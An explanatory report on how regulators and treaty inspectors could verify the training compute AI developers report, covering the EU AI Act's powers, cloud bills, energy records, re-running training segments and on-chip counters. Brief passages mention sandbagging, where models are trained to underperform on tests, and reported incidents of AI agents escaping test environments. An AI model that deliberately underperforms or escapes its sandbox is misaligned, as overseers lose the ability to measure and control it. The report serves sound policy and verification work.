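A "Confident" estimate can therefore reveal a tenfold error but not a twofold one. If a provider reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP and Epoch AI's estimate was 8 × 10^25, the range would start at 2.7 × 10^25, well above both the report and the threshold. If the estimate was 1.6 × 10^25, the range would start at 5.3 × 10^24 and include the reported figure, even if the provider had reported only half the true amount.

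Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with hardware details to estimate the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Combining estimates improves accuracy if their errors are independent. For example, if two estimates are each accurate to within a factor of three, their geometric mean is accurate to within a factor of about 2.2. In practice, estimates of one model often share a source or an assumption, which makes the improvement smaller.

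Outsiders can sometimes rule out a large run from the number of chips a company has. A developer with 3,000 H100s couldn't reach 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic even by running them at full speed for a year. Chip counts are much less informative for the largest companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five of them use for research, training and serving customers. About 29,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, so whether a company with far more chips than that did such a run depends on how it divided its capacity.

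A list like Epoch AI's is most useful for finding models that a provider should have reported to the regulator but didn't. It helps least with models near the threshold, such as Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An estimation error of 10%, or one batch of private synthetic data, could be enough to put such a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and only the developer's records can show which side it is really on.

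## How a regulator can check a reported figure

A provider may declare a model but report too little compute, or it may train a model above the threshold and declare nothing. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems because they need different evidence. A regulator can test a declared figure starting from the provider's own records. It has no such starting point for an undeclared run, so it has to look for companies with enough chips for one, or for models that seem too capable to have been trained below the threshold.

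### What the EU can demand

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

A regulator's most useful power for checking compute is requesting documents. Article 91, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission request a provider's technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That is broad enough to cover job records, chip invoices and token counts. The request can only go to the model's provider, so the Commission can't use Article 91 to demand records from a cloud company that only rented out the chips, but it can ask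 the provider for its copies of the bills.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

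These evaluations are better suited to measuring a model's capabilities than its training compute. The Commission could use the weights to confirm the number of active parameters, but not the number of training tokens. The hosting infrastructure may not be the cluster that trained the model. The regulation's list doesn't include training logs. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Commission could still ask for them, but a provider might object that the records of a finished run aren't part of the model.

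The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which protects a provider whose honest forecast turns out too low. It can also fine a provider for a misleading answer to an information request, even if the model is below the threshold.

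The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. Providers therefore have good reason to keep their job logs long after training ends.

If nobody has notified the Commission of a model, the Commission can still designate it on criteria other than compute, without proving that the provider's figure was wrong.

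### What regulators have done so far

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They presumably also have to test models for dangerous capabilities, which leaves little time for auditing compute.

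No regulator is publicly known to have challenged a developer's compute figure. The Commission has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they concern safety incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies over incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. The Commission's confidential dialogues with the companies may have covered compute, but there is no public evidence that they did.

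Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026, so an outsider who believes a model passed 10^25 FLOP can't tell whether its provider notified the Commission.

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, because providers' most demanding duties depend on what they declare about themselves.

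American states have fewer ways to check a figure. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own safety framework. But SB 53 requires no compute filing that officials could check, and it has no equivalent of Article 92. Compute would probably come up only if a developer defended itself by claiming that its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Starting in January 2027, New York's new office could at least ask for a figure.

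### Comparing the provider's two estimates

The easiest check is to ask for both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the Commission can already request all the inputs. Comparing the two estimates can reveal a forgotten training phase, a wrong peak speed or a utilisation figure that measures the wrong thing.

A regulator can compare a compute estimate based on parameters and tokens with one based on GPU-hours, but the comparison can't expose a company that falsifies both sets of figures consistently. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and about 8.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. If it reports 12 trillion tokens and 5.1 million hours, both methods give about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model appears to be below the EU threshold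 of 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap between two compute estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That is a sensible standard for accusing a provider, but it is too lenient for deciding when to ask questions. A provider whose hardware records gave 4 × 10^25 FLOP could submit an architecture-based estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and stay well within the tenfold limit. Asking for an explanation whenever the estimates differ by more than a factor of two would take little effort.

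### Energy records

A regulator can make a third estimate from electricity use. It divides the energy by the power each chip draws to get chip-hours, then applies the hardware formula. Annex XI of the AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

Suppose a provider reports 10 gigawatt-hours for a run on H100s. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws between 1 and 1.4 kilowatts, the run took 7.1 to 10 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the run used 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the range widens to 5.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. A regulator can therefore use energy records to detect a tenfold understatement, but not to determine whether a run near the threshold crossed it. Energy records are even less informative about reinforcement learning, because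 generating rollouts takes a lot of power but little arithmetic.

The energy figure may not be independent either. Annex XI allows a provider that doesn't know its model's energy consumption to base the figure on the computing resources it used. A regulator that converted such a figure back into operations would recover the provider's own claim. Meter readings from the data centre or bills from the electricity supplier would be much better evidence.

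Power use can also point to undeclared training runs. Training the open language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average (3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari), while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw at least 100 megawatts. Infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared site. But climate simulations, other scientific computing, and chips that serve chatbot users also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

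### Cloud billing and workload records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already log the type of chip, the chip-hours, the network connections and the power draw to bill customers and detect fraud. These records are good evidence of what a developer used because the developer doesn't want to pay for chips it didn't use, and the cloud company doesn't want to provide them for free.

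Bills show how much computing a customer could have done, which is usually more than it did. Suppose a developer rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days and reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model it trained on them. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have done 7.7 × 10^25 operations, so the reported figure implies a utilisation of about 10%. The developer may have used the rest of the time for experiments or to serve customers. The bill therefore doesn't prove that the figure is false, but the regulator can ask the developer what else it used the chips for.

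Workload records can help a regulator check a reported figure. According to Ansari, software that classifies computing jobs from signals such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody in those tests was trying to hide training, and researchers haven't systematically tested what happens when a developer disguises it as something else. Accuracy drops when a developer splits a run among several cloud companies.

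Cloud companies could help find undeclared runs by identifying their large customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, included a basic version of this for foreign customers. Ansari describes a proposal in which the cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could stay below the warning level by renting from several companies, so the cloud companies would have to share their totals with each other or with a regulator.

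These checks work less well when the developer and the cloud company are the same business. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so a regulator would be checking one set of the company's records against another. Those records may be as accurate as a bill, but no outside party has a reason to dispute them.

The other weakness is location, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues. The Commission can fine a foreign provider that sells its model in the EU, but a foreign cloud company that only hosted the training may have no duties under the Act's rules for model providers. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which providers ask their cloud companies for usage records and submit them as proof. This would help honest providers support their figures, and the Commission would at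 least learn something if a provider refused to ask.

### A ceiling from known chips

A regulator that knows how many chips a company has can calculate the most it could have done with them. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

100,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

This limit depends on the assumed utilisation. At full speed, the same chips could do 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. A regulator can prove that a claim is impossible only by comparing it with these higher figures.

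A regulator also can't tell from the ceiling how the chips were used. A total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could come from one training run above California's threshold, thirty runs at the EU's threshold, or three months of answering customers' questions. At 40% utilisation, this cluster could train a model to 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

Regulators need a list of large clusters and their owners to calculate ceilings. Companies announce some of this information themselves, as Meta did with its purchase of 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues suggest that governments could also require reports from cluster owners and chip sellers, and reserve satellite images and other intelligence for suspected persistent fraud.

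Executive Order 14110's reporting limit of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. The cluster in the example would have been just too small to report, even though a cluster a tenth of its size could pass the EU threshold in about a month.

### Performance that seems too good

A regulator can also roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, as Epoch AI does. Erben and colleagues suggest using such estimates for spot checks on models that providers say are clearly below the threshold. The method needs no confidential information and also works for undeclared models, as long as the regulator can use them.

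Better data, a better training method or distillation can also produce a high score, so it doesn't show that the provider under-reported. A low score isn't reliable either, because developers can train or instruct a model to do badly on tests (sandbagging).

Perplexity, a related measure, shows how well a model predicts text. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as a way to measure this, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

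An argument made about how to pace AI development is also relevant to checking compute. Scaling laws predict how prediction error falls as pre-training compute rises, so perplexity, which measures that error, should track pre-training compute more closely than exam-style benchmarks do. Kaplan's objections still apply. A provider could make its model worse at predicting text before handing it over, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers rather than accurate text prediction, so much of the compute spent on it might not show up in perplexity at all.

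### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a provider misreported on purpose. An engineer who schedules training jobs may know about a run that the provider never reported, and staff at a cloud company may know that a customer used far more chips than it declared. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, which protects them from retaliation.

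This whistleblower protection may be hard to enforce for employees in California or Beijing, where many of the relevant engineers work. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report violations to the attorney general, but its main protections cover people responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineers who keep the compute logs may not qualify. A whistleblower also has to know that something is wrong, which is difficult when experts disagree about whether an abandoned run or a scoring model counts toward the reported figure.

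### When a provider could file

The value of a notification depends partly on when it arrives. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a provider learns more about its eventual total:

| Point in development | Usual timing | What the provider knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate size, maximum compute available | Very uncertain |
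| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, draft training plan | Still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and settings | The method may change |
| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips | Regulator has little time to prepare |
| Start of training | First day | Actual chip use | Company has already committed the money |
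| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | Final total | Too late to prevent anything |

They recommend the fourth point, when the provider has a reliable forecast but hasn't yet spent most of the compute. The Act gives companies two weeks to notify the Commission, so a company that commits its chips three days before training could notify on the eleventh day of the run and still be on time.

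Even at this point, a provider may not know whether it will cross the threshold. Suppose it reserves 10,000 H100s, expects 40% utilisation and plans to train for 25 to 35 days. The total would be between 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues want regulators to define how certain a provider must be before it has to notify. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the provider's estimate, so a provider that expects to train for 30 days, and therefore to use 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, should notify.

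In continuous training, a provider doesn't commit to the whole run at a single moment. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider notify the regulator when it adopts a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

### What a checkable file would contain

At the fourth point, Erben and colleagues propose that the provider submit the planned chips for each training phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the estimation method with its assumptions, the shortest and longest planned training times, and a timeline. They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of the technical detail they want, although it lacks full information about the training data and a specific timeline.

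A forecast can be perfectly reasonable and still differ from what happened, so the regulator also needs records from after training. Combining Erben and colleagues' documentation list with the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would give a file like this:

| Record | What a regulator could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips in each phase | Purchase records, cloud bills |
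| Running time from the job scheduler | Electricity readings, cloud bills |
| Utilisation, number format and how the provider measured them | Tokens processed per second, counters on the chips |
| Active parameters | The model's weights |
| Tokens in each phase, including rollouts and discarded synthetic data | Training and generation logs |
| Work the provider left out, and the rule that allows it | Chip-hours on the same clusters that the report doesn't explain |

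The last row matters because a provider can get all the arithmetic right and still leave out something that counts.

### How this compares with a financial audit

Financial auditors confirm a company's bank balance with the bank, test a sample of transactions against invoices and contracts, and check that the totals add up. A compute auditor could do much the same with cloud bills, job logs and chip purchases, but would have no agreed accounting standard to apply. If a developer owns its data centres, there is also no outside party to confirm its figures as a bank would, at least until chips can produce records that their owner can't alter.

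Auditors also examine the whole company, which makes it harder to hide a cost by moving it to another project. A regulator could similarly ask a provider to account for all its chip-hours in a year, including those used for the declared model, for experiments and for serving customers. This would make it harder to understate the declared model's compute by assigning some of it elsewhere, and any unexplained hours might point to an undeclared run.

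Checking a reported figure against a company's total chip-hours would require very accurate records of the company's other work. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation uses about 7 million of them, or 3%. If the records of other work were off by 5%, the regulator could miss a run large enough to trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties.

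## Technical means of verifying a training run

The developer or one of its suppliers keeps the job logs, cloud bills and token counts. Researchers have proposed ways to test the computation itself, by repeating parts of it, measuring the electricity it uses or having chips count their own operations. Much of this work is about treaties, where each government has to assume that the other might cheat and has the means to do it well. Simpler versions of these tests are often enough for a regulator that oversees companies under its own laws.

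### Re-running parts of the training

Training is a long chain of small steps. Anyone who has a model's parameters at one point, plus the data and settings for the next few hundred steps, can repeat those steps and should arrive at almost the same parameters. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, builds a verification scheme on this fact:

1. Each chip holds part of the model during training. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies that part to storage and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. It keeps the hash where the chip's owner can't alter it.
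2. The developer saves a training record, which contains the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to supply the record of the run that produced it.
4. The inspector re-runs randomly chosen segments of that record and compares each result with the next checkpoint.

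The re-running takes place on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so the developer's data and parameters stay secret. Once a record has passed, the inspector can calculate the training compute from it. The inspector could also use software to count the operations in a re-run segment and scale that count up to the whole run.

Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original. It wouldn't give an exact match either, because the effects of small hardware differences build up. Repeating only short segments largely avoids both problems.

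Shavit also calculates how many chips to inspect. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and spends a year on a run of about 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, the run needs only 314 of the chips, and about 95% of those log a snapshot in any 30 days. Inspecting 771 random chips over the year gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of these snapshots. Real runs use more chips because they run below full speed, which makes them easier to find. But snapshots from before a run reaches the threshold don't prove that it crossed it, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold.

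Shavit estimates that monitoring every large AI chip in the world for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### How many segments to re-run

If a share f of the segments in a record is false and the inspector re-runs k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

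P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments that are false | 10 re-run | 29 re-run | 100 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 25% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes similar spot-checks for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, it gives the same 65% chance that checking 10 blocks will find at least one false one.

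The number of segments to re-run depends on the share that is false and hardly at all on the length of the run. If a developer divides a 10^25 FLOP run into 1,000 segments, re-running 29 of them takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 8.5 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the run is divided into 10,000 segments, re-running 29 would take less than a day, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, and each may take up terabytes.

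In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on three types of small neural network. They faked the last 10%, 30% or 50% of some training runs and re-ran 10 segments of each, drawn at random. According to the formula, at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of the fakes should pass. In the tests, 31% to 49% passed when 10% of the run was faked, 2% to 4% when 30% was faked, and none when 50% was faked. The excess over 35% seems to be mostly chance. For the network type with the most passes, 21 of the 22 fakes that passed did so because none of the 10 segments drawn was a faked one.

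Statistical detectors were also tested on logged training statistics alone, without re-running any training. None was much better than a coin flip at spotting fabricated records, so a regulator that only reads a developer's training logs could miss one.

The largest network in these tests had about 500,000 parameters, so a model with 100 billion is 200,000 times larger. Noise was already a problem at this size. Image classifiers' calculations don't repeat exactly on the chips used, so the tolerance sometimes had to be as loose as 84% of the distance the parameters moved during a segment. Full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the network, mainly because the verifier also trained a reference model. The spot-check is the part worth scaling up, because it took under 1.5 seconds and caught most of the fakes.

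The formula also assumes that the developer commits to the whole record before learning which segments the inspector will choose. Nobody has proved that a developer can't construct a false record that passes. Shavit leaves this as an open problem but notes that inspectors have one advantage, because the developer must hand over its record without knowing all the tests they will apply.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check this way. A developer can't commit to the training data in advance, because the model generates it during training. A verifier who re-runs only the updates also can't tell how many rollouts the developer generated and discarded.

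### What re-running can't find

Re-running segments of a training run checks only the computation in the submitted record. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 4 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the developer submits only the pre-training record, every segment in it is genuine, so re-running any number of them cannot reveal the omission. The same is true if the developer leaves out a later stage of training.

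Shavit's logging chips would close part of this gap, because every snapshot would need a matching record. Each run would also have to start from random parameters that the inspector can reproduce, so that a developer could not present one long run as several short ones. Without logging chips, the inspector needs an account of everything the developer's chips did.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting takes the most computation a set of chips could have done in a period and subtracts the computation their owner can show they did. If the remainder is too small for a training run above the threshold, the owner can't have done an undeclared run of that size on those chips in that period.

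*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declarations of compute use are true from ruling out undeclared use. Re-running declared computations helps to check the declarations. Accounting for compute helps to rule out undeclared use, but only in data centres the inspector knows about.

Here is an invented account for 20,000 H100s over 30 days:

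| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.5 |
| Serving customers | 4.2 |
| Experiments | 1.1 |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.3 |
| Unexplained | 0.3 |
| **Total capacity** | **14.4** |

At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the unexplained hours would allow about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far below 10^25. But if as many hours were unexplained every month, they would allow 1.3 × 10^25 operations over a year, so the inspector has to carry the unexplained hours forward from month to month.

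The account also depends on its other rows being accurate. An inspector could re-run samples of the declared training and experiments, but compute declared for serving customers is harder to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the connections of chips declared for this work. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code.

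Ansari is more doubtful about networking limits, because newer training methods need much less communication between chips. The limits also wouldn't stop chips from generating rollouts or synthetic data, which needs little communication but counts toward the EU total if the output stays private.

### Declared and executed operations

An inspector who can measure the operations the chips performed doesn't need to work in chip-hours. But the measured total may be higher than the declared one even if the developer is honest. For example, a developer might declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25, and say that the difference comes from recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

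Both figures could be correct, because the EU lets providers leave recomputation out. The difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is half the EU threshold, so an inspector shouldn't accept recomputation as the explanation without checking it.

Full recomputation adds only a third, which would bring the total to about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. The remaining 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP could come from padding, or from steps that the developer repeated after hardware failures. To check, the inspector can re-run a segment with the developer's own software and compare the operations the chips perform with the declared operations. A ratio of 1.5, as in the full run, would explain the gap, while a ratio of 1.33 would leave the 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained.

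The inspector also has to judge whether a declared job needed all the time it took. If it could have finished in 20 days but took 30, the chips had spare capacity that the account doesn't show. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem because it requires estimating the best utilisation a given job could achieve on a given cluster.

Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing clusters, but nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from the copied data that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

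### Estimating operations from power use

Every operation takes energy, so an inspector could try to estimate the number of operations from a power reading. An experiment published in 2026 tested this on two linked Nvidia V100 chips, using a program that imitates the pre-training of a language model. The estimator had no access to the program's code and used three signals: power draw, how often the memory was active, and traffic between the chips. It worked roughly like this:

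operations ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The experimenter ran 88 configurations ten times each, with different model shapes, sequence lengths and batch sizes. The experimenter used a random two thirds of the configurations to set the constants in the formula and the rest to test it, repeated this with 200 random splits, and compared the estimates with PyTorch's operation counter.

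| Estimator | Median error on configurations not used for calibration |
|---|---|
| Formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

The formula was slightly more accurate with power alone than with all three signals, which is encouraging because a power meter is much easier to install than a device that reads memory activity. But the neural network did best, and its inputs included all three signals and the length of the run, so the results don't show that power alone is enough for the best estimate.

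An error of 10.4% would be well within the European Commission's 30% margin, but this figure is a median, so half the errors were larger. The test conditions were also favourable. The experiment used two V100s, which are several generations old, while frontier developers use tens of thousands of newer chips. The test models were small and trained on random tokens, and all the runs used 16-bit numbers and kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time. When the experimenter tried to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%.

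Reinforcement learning would probably cause much larger errors. Chips generating rollouts draw a lot of power while doing little arithmetic, as they did in Olmo 3's training, so an estimator calibrated on pre-training could overstate the number of operations many times over.

The readings in the V100 experiment came from the chips' own sensors, which a rival government would have no reason to trust. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that even with a perfect separate meter, power readings alone could, in the worst case, leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. The figure was about 6% under the tightest extra conditions, which include re-running the declared work.

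Power measurements may therefore be more useful for confirming declared work than for estimating compute from scratch. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests such a check, which worked only when its reference data covered every declared type of work. A developer that keeps changing its training software would have to keep supplying new reference runs.

### Chips that count operations and sign the result

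Measuring inside the chip would avoid much of this guesswork. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would monitor the data and instructions passing in and out and could sign statements about them. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret key used for signing. A developer could then prove that a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number or anything else about the run.

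Counting operations is easy on one chip but harder on thousands that keep exchanging results. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a running total with each result, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000, because A's operations would be counted twice.

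*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a scheme that avoids this by keeping a separate count for every chip. At the start, each chip restarts with an empty memory, a new identity number and a count of zero. Whenever a chip sends data, it attaches its list of counts for all the chips that could have influenced that data. The receiving chip adds any new chips to its own list and, for chips already there, keeps the higher count. The finished model leaves the cluster with the list attached as a signed certificate. For a million chips, the list would be only about 30 megabytes.

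The same certificates could help account for synthetic data. If a company generated a dataset on such chips and sold it, the buyer could add the seller's count to its own without counting any chip twice. Data without a certificate would need its origin explained another way, because it could contain the results of earlier computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect samples and attest that people wrote the text. For the EU's total, it might be enough to confirm that the data was publicly accessible.

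The certified figure would still differ from the legal one. It includes every operation that could have affected the model, so it would cover recomputation, which EU providers can leave out. But it might miss compute used to generate synthetic data that never left the chip, and the EU counts the compute spent on discarded samples. A certified figure well below a threshold would be strong evidence that the legal figure is also below it, if the developer could also account for discarded data. A certified figure slightly above the threshold would need the same itemised explanation as any other estimate.

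Nobody can buy such a chip yet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace others in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding the processor to existing hardware, for example by replacing the network card, could be faster, but the processor would be easier to bypass. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that encryption would use roughly 3% of an H100's computing power for all traffic over its fast links to other chips, and 11% for everything moving in and out of its memory.

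A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters already built into the H100. Ansari points out that these counters track FLOPs and suggests adapting them for domestic rules where companies cooperate. They were meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, so they would offer weak protection against a determined cheat.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves

In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace both the inspector's re-running and the special chip. These proofs let one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A developer could publish a proof that its training run had a certain number of steps on a model of a certain size, and anyone could check it.

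Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it covers. In 2023, Shavit considered these methods unworkable for large training runs. Three years later, Ansari still found no production-grade system that could handle frontier training without prohibitive overhead. Even a proof that required little computation would cover only the run the developer chose to prove, so the developer could still omit other work.

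Secure enclaves are closer to use. An enclave is a protected area of a chip that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip can also use a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a report of which software it ran. If the developer and regulator agreed on a program that trains the model and counts the operations, the signed report would show that the developer had run that exact program. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on similar records of how a model was trained.

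Nvidia's H100 has an enclave, but in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that Nvidia's implementation didn't yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would. Large-scale training needs protection across a whole cluster, which Ansari still described as unavailable in April 2026. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's SGX enclaves, and designers of such systems generally don't try to stop sophisticated attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which the developer has in a compute audit.

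### What a domestic regulator could use now

Ansari rates how ready 20 hardware mechanisms are. The table gives the ratings for the methods in this section and what each would need.

| Method | Readiness | Needed for domestic reporting | Also needed for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | Needs research | Saved checkpoints, ordered data, a secure cluster | Chips that log snapshots, a cluster both sides trust |
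| Accounting for chip-hours | Not rated separately, but cloud records are usable now | Job records and bills | A complete list of each side's chips |
| Power measurement | Usable now for rough detection | Data-centre meter readings | Meters the owner can't alter |
| On-chip counting | Needs research | Counters already on some chips | Tamper-proof enclosures, designs both sides can inspect |
| Secure enclaves | Needs research | Support for whole clusters | Protection against physical attacks by a state |
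| Physical inspection | Usable now | Legal access to the site | Agreed rights to visit, including at short notice |

Unlike a treaty body, a domestic regulator has legal power over the companies it checks. Ansari also argues that protection against companies doesn't have to be perfect, as long as cheating costs more than complying.

A simple version of Shavit's scheme would suit domestic rules, even without special chips. During training, the developer would send the regulator hashes of its checkpoints and data order. The hashes would reveal nothing about the model but would prevent the developer from rewriting the record later. If the regulator had doubts, it could ask for the checkpoints and re-run a few dozen segments on a secure cluster. Comparing the record with the company's chip-hours for the same period would help reveal missing work. The scheme would still need a trial on large models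 first, to establish how closely a re-run segment should match the original. The developer would also have to know before training starts which checkpoints to keep.

### What a treaty between rivals would need

Governments that don't trust each other need several checks that don't depend on the same equipment or people. Baker and colleagues describe six: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the last three, which rely on people, the closest to ready, although a state that controls its own staff could weaken them. Without substantial further research, a state could probably get around the three technical checks.

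*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides treaty verification into three problems: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding chips that a country has hidden. Re-running and proofs of training both belong to the first. Koopmanschap and Barten think on-site inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-running would together be enough for that problem, partly because inspectors could shut a site down if doubts remained. To track new chips, they rely on the small number of factories that can make advanced chips.

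They expect that as thresholds fall, finding hidden chips will be the first task to become impossible. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the buildings it has identified house only about 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could train a model to 10^25 FLOP in about a month and to 10^26 FLOP in nearly ten months. A treaty with the higher threshold would therefore give inspectors much more time to find a hidden site before its training run reached the threshold.
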